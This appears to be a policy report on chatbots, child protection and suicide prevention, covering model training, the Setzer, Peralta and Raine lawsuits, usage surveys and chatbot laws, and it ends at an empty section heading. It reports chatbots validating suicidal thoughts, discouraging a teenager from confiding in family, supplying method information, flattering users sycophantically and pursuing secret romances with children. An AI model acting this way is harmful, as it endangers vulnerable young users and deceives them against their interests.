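# Protecting children and preventing self-harm in AI chatbots: shared aims and disputed rules

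## The cases, the products and the basic terms

AI chatbots are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best known of them, in November 2022. Most American teenagers now use one, and people of all ages confide in them about loneliness, depression and thoughts of suicide. Several families have sued chatbot companies after the deaths of their children. Legislators and regulators have responded with rules about what a chatbot may say to a child, how it must answer someone in crisis, which products children may use and whom the company must notify. Most of these rules treat anyone under 18 as a minor, though some use a different age.

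### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a network of numerical connections that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers train the network by giving it unfinished passages from books, articles and web pages and having it guess the next token, which is a word or part of one. When the guess is wrong, the training software adjusts the connections to make the next guess a little better, and it repeats this across trillions of words. The finished model holds patterns, not the documents themselves, and builds each answer one token at a time, according to *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis of a bill on children and chatbots from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

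A model with only this training continues text and has no particular tendency to help, so developers train it further. People compare alternative replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot until its replies earn higher predicted scores. Later training also covers what a chatbot should avoid. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and to answer with empathy. It also trains them to refer people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line (988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain).

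Training a chatbot on human approval can unintentionally produce what researchers call sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's own interests. People tend to like replies that agree with them, and if raters choose the flattering answer even slightly more often than the accurate one, the model learns that preference. In a 2026 paper in *Science* that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites, Cheng and colleagues found that AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often, on average, than people's answers did. After a single exchange with a sycophantic model, participants were less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and more convinced that they were right. Users also came to trust such models more and to want more of them, so a company that depends on return visits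 has little reason to fix the problem. Validating a user's belief that their family would be better off without them is more dangerous than validating their beliefs about a business plan.

Operators, the companies that offer chatbots to the public, add controls around the trained model. One such control is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's first message. An operator can use the same model with two different system prompts to offer a math tutor and a flirtatious character. A system prompt can also state that the user is 14 and list subjects to avoid.

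A classifier is a separate model that scores a message, a conversation or an account for one property, such as suicide risk or the user's likely age. The operator chooses a threshold and what happens above it, such as blocking a reply, displaying a crisis line or passing the conversation to a human reviewer. A low threshold catches more people at risk, but it also flags more people who aren't, such as a student writing an essay about *Hamlet*. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its classifiers had missed some replies, usually because a classifier had underestimated how severe the content was. Laws increasingly require operators to have a crisis protocol, which is a set procedure for responding to a user who expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Operators build these protocols from classifiers, thresholds and the actions they trigger.

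### Companions, assistants and degrees of risk

A companion chatbot is one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Character.AI, Replika and Nomi openly sell companionship. Their users choose or design a persona, often with a face and a voice, to act as a friend, lover, mentor or therapist. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, handles many tasks, from homework to computer code, and has no such role by default.

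The difference between companion and general-purpose chatbots depends on both the product and how a person uses it. Assembly staff observe that ChatGPT and Gemini write in the first person, use emotional language and can recall earlier chats. They also note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promoted ChatGPT's ability to act like a friend, and they conclude that general-purpose models can be companion chatbots too. Either kind can produce emotional dependence, in which a person's reliance on a chatbot for support displaces other people or makes stopping distressing.

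Clinicians distinguish between several terms for suicide risk that people mix up in everyday speech. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or any intent to act. Many people with ideation never go on to intent, preparation or an attempt. Self-harm is deliberate injury to oneself, whether or not the person wants to die. Clinicians call it non-suicidal self-injury when the person does not want to die. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots on simulated conversations with teenagers, keeps these categories separate because each calls for different questions and a different response. The distinctions also matter for statistics, since far more people mention suicidal thoughts than have a plan.

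### The cases that moved lawmakers

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. The company has acknowledged that he was a user, and his chat logs survive. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. She alleges that Character.AI's chatbots drew him into a romantic and sexualized attachment, that he withdrew from the people around him, and that in their last exchange a persona modeled on a television character encouraged him to come to it. Excerpts that *The New York Times* published that month also include an earlier message in which the same persona told him not to hurt himself. Both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and others, so no jury has weighed her claim that the app caused his death.

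Juliana Peralta of Colorado was 13 when she died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Setzer. She had been talking to Character.AI chatbots for months. Her family sued the company in September 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the family alleges that the chatbots manipulated her emotions, encouraged her to isolate herself and held sexual conversations with her that would have led to a criminal investigation in other circumstances. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18.

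Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. He had been using ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, and his case extended the debate beyond companion apps. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him extensive information about methods. In the last exchange quoted in their complaint, ChatGPT acknowledges his intent and offers to listen, but still answers his practical questions. OpenAI denied responsibility in its court answer that November, saying that he had had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the logs could be true, because a chatbot can repeatedly direct a user to help and still give dangerous answers at other times.

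OpenAI described much the same failure in general terms on the day the Raines sued. It said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline at the first mention of intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have ruled out. OpenAI named no user in the post, but the post establishes that the company knew about the weakness at the center of the Raine complaint.

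The Meta case concerns an internal document rather than a particular child. In August 2025 Reuters reported on Meta guidelines, more than 200 pages long, that set out what the company's chatbots could acceptably produce. The guidelines permitted "romantic or sensual" conversation with a child but prohibited descriptions of sexual acts in role-play with one. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages permitting such conversation erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The guidelines are direct evidence of what Meta's staff had approved, whereas the lawsuits offer weaker evidence of any company's intentions. The guidelines do not show how many children had such conversations.

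Parents have reported similar behavior from other products. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprints some of the reports they listed, including reports of chatbots with adult personas that pursued romances with children and told them to hide the relationship from their parents. The attorneys general gave these as examples and did not estimate how common such cases are.

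### How many people are involved

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, is one of the more careful counts of teenage chatbot use. Its survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in the fall of 2025, found that 64% use chatbots and about three in ten do so daily. Only about half of parents said their teenager used one. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) gave a similar share for a group that includes younger children.

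Those younger children often use products whose rules exclude them, since the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. Nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds, and more than a third of 9-year-olds, have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which draws on a national survey of 1,211 young people. Common Sense Media (2026), the advocacy group that runs the institute, gives a higher figure of 86% for ages 9 to 17, but this covers the use of AI in general.

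Estimates of companionship vary much more. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and that 52% used one at least a few times a month. The questionnaire excluded homework help but counted ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager used them "as companions", so respondents largely had to decide for themselves what qualified. Pew asked about particular activities and got much smaller numbers. McClain and colleagues report that 16% of teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Legislators can accurately quote either 72% or 12%, but the smaller figures are the better guide to how many teenagers rely on chatbots emotionally, since trying a companion app once is enough to be counted in the 72%.

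On mental health advice the main source is McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. Their survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, from November 2025, asked about advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the announcement of the study by the research organization where McBain works, gives the results:

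- 19.2% had used a chatbot this way, up from 13.1% a year earlier. That is about 8.2 million people, and close to the 19.8% who had received counseling from a professional.
- Nearly 43% of these users sought such advice at least monthly.
- 63% of them had told no one.

The question covers a bad day at school as well as a crisis, so the 19.2% does not measure suicide risk. Use was also more common at ages 18 to 21 than at 12 to 17, which helps explain why the figure is higher than Pew's 12%. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), which reports on another survey, found a similar share among young adults.

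Companies have usage data that surveys can't collect, but outsiders have to trust what they report. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch (Reuters story in Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). The average is reassuring about the typical user but less so about the few who worry clinicians, because 2% of a very large group is still a lot of teenagers.

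The most widely quoted figure on suicide comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 1.2 million people a week, including adults and minors. About 0.05% of messages met a looser standard that also counts implicit signs and suicidal ideation. The share of weekly users who showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot was also 0.15%, and the two groups overlap.

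OpenAI cautions that small changes in method can change these numbers a great deal. For example, if 1,000 users in a million are planning suicide, and a classifier catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, it will flag about 1,900 people. More than half of them will be flagged by mistake, and the measured rate will be nearly double the real one. A classifier that misses indirect language would instead underestimate the rate. The estimate is also more than a year old. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, from October 2026, puts ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion, and the old percentage may no longer apply to them.

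### What the evidence shows about cause

None of these figures measures an effect. Many teenagers attempt suicide and many use chatbots, so the two will often coincide by chance. On a RAND podcast, Ryan McBain said that about one in five teenagers would qualify for a diagnosis of depression and about one in ten have attempted suicide at some point. If 64% of teenagers use chatbots, then about six in every hundred, or more than a million Americans, would have done both even if the two were unrelated.

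People in distress also seek chatbots out. RAND found that young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health were more likely to use chatbots for mental health advice. Comparing users with non-users could therefore make chatbots look harmful even if they were doing some good. The lawsuits are also a selected sample, since families sue after a death and conversations that went well don't lead to complaints.

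Chat logs are better evidence than any of this, but only on the narrower question of whether a product gave a child a dangerous answer. A legislature can reasonably forbid such answers without proof that one of them caused a death. The logs can't show how the same teenager would have fared with a different reply or with no chatbot. A trial could in principle test that, but deaths are too rare. In the United States, roughly ten in every 100,000 people aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year, so even in a trial with 100,000 teenagers, researchers would expect only about ten deaths a year. They have to study milder outcomes and use those to estimate the effect on suicide.

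Some of that research points toward harm. The sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues show a causal effect, though on how people judge their own quarrels. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 adults, in which those who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but let participants decide how much to use it, so loneliness may have driven the use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that psychiatrists had seen dozens of patients with delusions after long chatbot conversations, though the doctors do not say that chatbots were the cause. Mock and colleagues cite research that finds attachment to AI companions among adolescents, and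 they note that nobody yet knows how widespread it is or how it affects them.

Users mostly report that chatbots help. In the RAND survey, 92% of the young people who had sought advice called it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers warn that this may reflect flattery more than good guidance, which is a fair warning because people rate sycophantic replies highly.

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024) makes a stronger claim. Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 adult students who used Replika, and 30 of them (3%) reported that the chatbot had halted their suicidal thoughts. Their accounts should be taken seriously, but the study had no comparison group, and a survey of current users cannot reach anyone who quit or died.

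The evidence of benefit includes a randomized trial of treatment. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave a purpose-built therapy chatbot to about half of 210 adults for four weeks. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell further in that group than among people on a waiting list. The researchers excluded anyone who was actively suicidal, and staff monitored the conversations. The trial makes it credible that a carefully supervised chatbot can relieve symptoms in adults, but it offers much less support for relying on an ordinary assistant to help a teenager in crisis.

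The value of a chatbot's help depends on what help the person would otherwise have had. McBain told the RAND podcast that about 40% of the young people in difficulty receive no formal care, and some of them may have nobody to turn to except a chatbot. For others, the chatbot may replace someone who could have stepped in. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and kept them from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. Her mother, Laura Reiley, has written that the chatbot did not kill Sophie but made it easier for her to hide how ill she was.

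## How wide the agreement is and what it covers

Since 2025, Republicans and Democrats have voted together for chatbot rules in Congress and in more than a dozen states, often by wide margins, even though researchers have not settled how much harm chatbots do. But the two parties agree mainly on a few basic protections, and support drops when a bill goes further.

### Votes, letters and polls

On April 30, 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22-0 to advance the GUARD Act, a bill that would ban AI companions for minors (eWeek, *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*, 2026). Its lead sponsors, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, come from opposite parties. Parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths or injuries watched the vote (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes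 Committee*, 2026). Their presence gave any senator with doubts good reason to save them for later. At least two of the senators who voted for the bill, Ted Cruz and Adam Schiff, were also backing a milder one, the CHATBOT Act, which would let children use chatbots through accounts their parents manage.

California's votes on SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, are firmer evidence because they produced a law. The Senate passed the bill 39-0 and the Assembly passed it 64-4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. About a dozen of the Assembly's 80 members cast no vote, and California legislators often withhold a vote when they would rather not go on record against a popular bill. The senators voted on an earlier text, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection already listed the 39-0 result in its July 1 analysis.

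State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, have twice written jointly to AI companies. In August 2025, after Reuters published Meta's internal guidelines, 44 of them warned leading companies that they would be held accountable if they knowingly harmed children. In December, 42 attorneys general sent a list of 16 requests, including safety tests before release, outside audits, a named executive responsible for sycophantic output, and a recall procedure for any chatbot that a company could not fix. They also asked each company to publish a protocol stating whether and when it would report conversations about self-harm to parents, mental health professionals or the police. They did not say what the protocol should contain, and legislators have since taken different approaches.

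Signing a letter is easy for an attorney general, and fewer have gone to court. Eight states jointly sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT violated their consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, according to the Associated Press story *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (ABC News, 2026).

Polls also suggest broad support for AI safeguards, but they are little help in deciding what to enact. While campaigning for an earlier California bill in 2025, Common Sense Media claimed in *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* that Americans of both parties favored AI safeguards by nine to one. Gallup found in the same year that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Gallup's question at least included a tradeoff,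 but it wasn't about children or chatbots. Someone who favors safeguards may still object to showing an ID before using a chatbot, or to software that scans a teenager's messages for signs of distress.

The House of Representatives was much more divided on June 29, 2026, when it voted on the KIDS Act, a package of 14 proposals on social media, chatbots and parental controls (White, *US House passes the KIDS Act*). The bill passed 267-117, with 11 votes more than it needed under a fast-track procedure that requires support from two-thirds of those voting. Republicans supported it 162-32, while Democrats split 104-85 (House Republican Cloakroom, *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 29, 2026*, 2026).

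Most of what divided members had little to do with chatbots. House negotiators had left out a "duty of care", an obligation on platforms to design their products with children's safety as a primary consideration. The Senate's version of the same legislation is built around that duty. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) also describes disputes over age checks, free speech and the power of the states. A coalition of 44 attorneys general warned that the bill could limit their authority to enforce stronger protections, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited their warning when she voted no. (The coalition's size matches that of the August 2025 letter by coincidence; one group was writing to companies and the other to Congress.)

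Supporters have different views of the bill. Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval* describes it as a federal minimum that states could exceed, and quotes Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who voted yes, calling it "a good first step." Rep. Watson Coleman, a New Jersey Democrat, objected that it left out social media's effect on mental health and called it a half measure (Office of Rep. Watson Coleman, 2026). Rep. Chip Roy, a Republican, praised parts of the bill but wanted more respect for the role of families (Office of Rep. Chip Roy, *Rep. Roy Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026).

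The package has stalled in the Senate for similar reasons. Key senators gave it little chance in its current form, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Blumenthal, a lead sponsor of the GUARD Act and one of the strictest senators on chatbots, had urged House members to reject the package because he thought the parts outside its chatbot rules were too weak. It was the only children's package with chatbot rules that had passed either chamber. A Senate committee later advanced four bills of its own, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

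### What the state laws have in common

California and New York passed the first companion chatbot laws in 2025. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counts 14 more laws on companion chatbots or similar products by July 1, 2026. Democrats fully controlled the government in six of the states that passed them, and Republicans in eight. Stricter definitions give lower counts. In *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) list 11 chatbot laws from 2026. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count 12 states with companion laws, including the two from 2025. Ten states with 2026 laws appear in both: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington.

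These were a small part of what legislators proposed. By November the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) had counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. The Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) found earlier in the year that Democrats had introduced 53% of chatbot bills and Republicans 46%. Federal pressure may have brought the parties together. President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and Brennen suggests that this exception helped steer legislators toward the subject.

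Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, find that all 12 laws require operators to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a crisis protocol that includes referral to outside help. Ten of them, all but New York's and Rhode Island's, add duties toward minors, which generally include measures to block sexually explicit content. The ban on sexual content is probably the least controversial of the three rules, but not all 12 laws include it. New York added such a ban in a separate law in October 2026.

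California's SB 243, for example, prohibits an operator from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must state clearly that the chatbot is not human.

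When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the child that the chatbot is AI and display a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. It must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing images of sexually explicit conduct or stating that the child should engage in such conduct. The rule does not cover written romance that stops short of this, although several of the families' lawsuits describe romantic attachments. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report covers how many crisis referrals an operator has issued and what procedures it uses, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). These reports could give outside researchers their first regular count of crisis referrals.

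Other states kept this outline and changed the details. The reminder intervals in the table come from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), and most of the rest comes from Tobey and colleagues.

| Law | Reminder that the chatbot is AI | Crisis protocol | Rules for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Every three hours for known minors | Referral to a crisis service; operator publishes the protocol | No sexual images; no urging toward sexual conduct |
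| New York, S 3008C (2025) | Every three hours for all users | Referral to a crisis service | None in this law |
| Oregon, SB 1546 (2026) | Every three hours for minors | Further intervention, designed with clinical expertise, if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts | Limits on sexual and manipulative content |
| Washington, HB 2225 (2026) | Every three hours for adults, hourly for minors | Also covers self-harm related to eating disorders | Limits on sexual content and manipulative features |
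| Colorado, HB 1263 (2026) | Every three hours for all users | Escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis | Operator must estimate users' ages; no rewards at unpredictable intervals |

Oregon's addition matters more than the intervals. It is the only one of the 12 states that requires operators to use clinical expertise in deciding what to do when a user continues after seeing a referral phone number. A referral rule covers the first time a user mentions suicide, and an operator can comply by displaying the same number repeatedly. By OpenAI's own account, Adam Raine received more than 100 suggestions to seek help.

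Agreement has been much harder to reach on features that encourage attachment, such as flattery or a chatbot's claim to miss the user. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a table by a consumer group that campaigns for such rules, sorts state bills by what they would prevent. As of June 23, 2026, nine of the bills against "extreme harms", such as encouragement of suicide, had become law and 13 had failed. Of the bills that would protect minors from "manipulative features", one had become law, in Washington, and 25 had failed. The labels are Public Citizen's own. Many state bills fail because a session ends before anyone votes on them, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. California and New York both enacted protections against manipulative features a few months later.

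### How California got from SB 243 to Adam's Law

In 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on children and chatbots, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, and vetoed another, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064. AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm and holding sexually explicit conversations. Newsom called such interactions "abhorrent" but argued that the bill could unintentionally keep minors from using chatbots at all. His worry was reasonable, because a system that composes its own sentences can always produce a harmful one, and a company could therefore struggle to show that its product was incapable of these harms. Newsom promised to work with the legislature on another bill in 2026.

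Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, drafted a ballot initiative instead, and OpenAI drafted a competing one. On January 9, 2026, the two announced that they would merge their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026). Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the compromise the strongest measure of its kind in the country's history.

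Many of Steyer's usual allies disagreed. In March, a coalition of child safety and civil society groups published an open letter urging people to oppose "OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations". Children Now, an advocacy group, wrote that the initiative had many loopholes and would be hard to enforce. The procedure was also a problem, because the California legislature generally cannot amend an initiative without voter approval unless the initiative's text allows it. Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the initiative on hold. By July, according to the Assembly committee, both supporters and opponents of the bill that replaced it preferred to settle the question in the legislature.

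That bill, SB 1119, kept much of the initiative's framework, including age assurance, risk assessments and independent audits. Common Sense Media, the Los Angeles school district and the California Catholic Conference supported it. A teachers' union wanted it to also forbid chatbots from simulating friendship with children. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless lawmakers made it less prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network complained that the costs would fall hardest on startups.

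Lawmakers narrowed the bill in some ways over the summer and broadened it in others. The June 25 version required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any "covered harm", which included financial harm and discrimination. Under the final bill, as Padilla's office summarizes it, parents receive notice when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or when the operator knows that the child has self-harmed. Families' right to sue was also narrowed to listed provisions, such as crisis referrals and parental notice. However, the final list of harmful outputs names romantic role-play, which the June list did not.

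OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of the bill on August 28, three days before it passed. In the letter, OpenAI endorsed age checks, audits and limits on advertising, and welcomed lawmakers' efforts to preserve what it called responsible uses of memory. As the bill stood in June, the default setting would have deleted a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed otherwise. The final bill limits memory by default, according to Padilla's office. It is unclear whether OpenAI influenced the changes. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman tried to lobby Gavin Newsom before kids AI chatbot safety* discusses reports that Altman sought out the governor shortly before the vote, but a person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week.

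OpenAI also had commercial reasons to support the law. On August 18 it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, which automatically applies stronger protections to anyone the company's software identifies as under 18. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, describes these protections alongside parental controls and alerts, all of which overlap with what SB 1119 requires. A company that has already built these features loses little when the law requires them of everyone, while a small competitor has to build them from scratch. OpenAI's endorsement is therefore weaker evidence that the requirements are easy to meet, though this doesn't make them bad requirements.

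Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026, as one of 13 bills on children and the internet. It had broader support than the social media law he signed the same day, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had asked him to veto (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OPB's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that Google has been helping to draft chatbot laws in other states around the country, and that technology companies have sought wording that would exempt some of their key products.

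### Rules in other countries

Governments elsewhere share the aim but have mostly regulated chatbots under existing laws. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has registered industry codes that took effect in March 2026. The codes require companion chatbot services to keep sexual, violent and self-harm material away from children, and to check users' ages if the chatbot could produce such material. Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 does not cover standalone chatbots.

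Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires the services it covers to protect children from pornography and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Parliament wrote it with search engines and social platforms in mind, and a private conversation with a chatbot fits neither category well. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by applying the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so those duties would cover the most serious cases.

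The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's age or other vulnerability to distort their behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 it has also required chatbot providers to make clear that users are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act has no equivalent of the American crisis protocol. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media.

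China's internet regulator proposed the most interventionist rules in its December 2025 draft on human-like AI services. If a user stated an intention to die by suicide, the provider would have to have a human take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship. The same draft forbade chatbots to generate content that endangers national security, so providers would also have to watch for political speech.

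Disclosure is the most widely shared requirement, and the American, European and Chinese texts all include some version of it. Crisis protocols are much less common. Australia and Britain concentrate on keeping harmful material from children, which is a different task from responding well to a child who brings up suicide. A chatbot that refused to discuss the subject might satisfy a content rule and still leave the child without help.

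### How people can agree on the aim and dispute the rules

Protecting children and preventing self-harm are what political scientists call valence issues, on which nearly everyone wants the same thing. Donald Stokes, in a 1963 article on party competition, distinguished these from position issues, such as the level of taxation, on which voters want different things. Corruption is also a valence issue, because no party campaigns in favor of it. On such issues, politicians compete over who can be trusted to deliver what everyone wants and who is to blame when it doesn't happen.

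Protecting children from chatbots is a valence issue, which is a reason for caution about the vote counts. Opposing a bill with "kids" in its name is hard to explain to voters, even for a legislator who thinks the bill will do nothing. Senator Maria Cantwell made this complaint about the House's KIDS Act, calling it "bad legislation with a good title" in remarks reprinted by PYMNTS. Stokes also held that whether a subject is a valence or a position issue is a matter of fact and can change. Brennen finds that this has begun to happen with chatbots. Republican bills are more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight, so the parties now differ on how to reach the goal they share.

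The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a second explanation in "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995). He argues that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on a particular outcome, and that courts and legislatures depend on this. A judge who cares about liberty and one who cares about welfare can sign the same ruling if neither insists on the reasons. The crisis protocol is this kind of agreement. A social conservative may support it because it protects the family, a consumer advocate because companies owe a duty to the people they profit from, and a company because it wants a clear standard to point to in court. They don't need to persuade each other, because they all accept that a chatbot should refer a suicidal teenager to a crisis line.

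Sunstein also describes the reverse, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. Newsom and the supporters of AB 1064, for example, condemned the same conversations but could not agree on a rule to prevent them. Legislators often leave such disagreements unresolved in the text of a law. State chatbot laws are full of phrases like "reasonable measures", which both sides can vote for because each expects a different reading. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories in New York's new law are broadly worded or undefined, and that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins. A regulator or a court will have to decide which behavior the law prohibits.

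Suppose a 16-year-old tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and asks it not to tell anyone, because the teenager is afraid of a parent. Everyone in the debate wants the teenager to be safe, but they disagree about what would achieve that. Someone who thinks parents are a child's best protection will want the chatbot to alert the parents, while someone who has worked with abused children may not.

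### The charge of moral panic

The breadth of the agreement worries some critics. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues that legislators respond to every new technology with the same reflex to protect children. It warns policymakers against reacting to "moral panic".

The 1950s campaign against comic books gives some weight to the warning that near-unanimous concern for children doesn't show that a threat is real. In 1954 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether comic books caused juvenile delinquency, and publishers responded with a code that drove most crime and horror comics off the shelves. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham had supplied much of the case against comics, and a researcher who later went through his files found that he had manipulated and invented evidence.

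ITIF rejects comparisons between chatbots and cigarettes because tobacco harms every child who uses it, while chatbots vary, some may help, and no research shows damage to health on a similar scale. It opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors, and legal limits on usage time or sycophancy. It wants parents to make most of these choices, with better controls. Civil liberties groups object for other reasons. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, criticizes even the milder of the Senate's chatbot bills, which is built around parents' accounts.

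The usual reply is that the evidence about chatbots is different in kind. Critics of comics had to guess what a child made of a page printed for every reader, whereas a chatbot writes its answer for one child and the log records it. Companies have also conceded some of the central facts. OpenAI said that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and Meta confirmed that its guidelines had allowed romantic talk with children. These admissions show that legislators were responding to something real, though not how common the harm is.

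ITIF agrees that recent suicides and other events establish a clear need for effective rules, and it endorses crisis referrals of the kind SB 243 requires. It goes further than most of the states in arguing that a chatbot that plays a role like that of a teacher, therapist or nurse should have similar duties to report abuse. It objects to particular remedies, more persuasively in some cases than in others. On sycophancy, it cites the study by Cheng and colleagues as proof that users prefer flattering models even when the advice is bad. But the same study also found harmful effects, so that preference is a reason for concern and a poor defense of sycophancy.

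ITIF's criticism of warning labels is stronger, because it applies to disclosure, which all 12 state companion laws require. ITIF argues that most users ignore labels and will dismiss reminders that a chatbot is not human without reading them, as they do cookie notices. Research quoted by the Assembly committee gives this argument some support, because it found that people who use companion chatbots often know well that they are not talking to a person and form attachments anyway. A reminder every three hours gives these users no new information. Disclosure may still protect a young child, or an adult who has lost track of what is real, but legislators probably favor it more for how little it burdens anyone than for this protection.

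## Which chatbots are covered and whether children may use them

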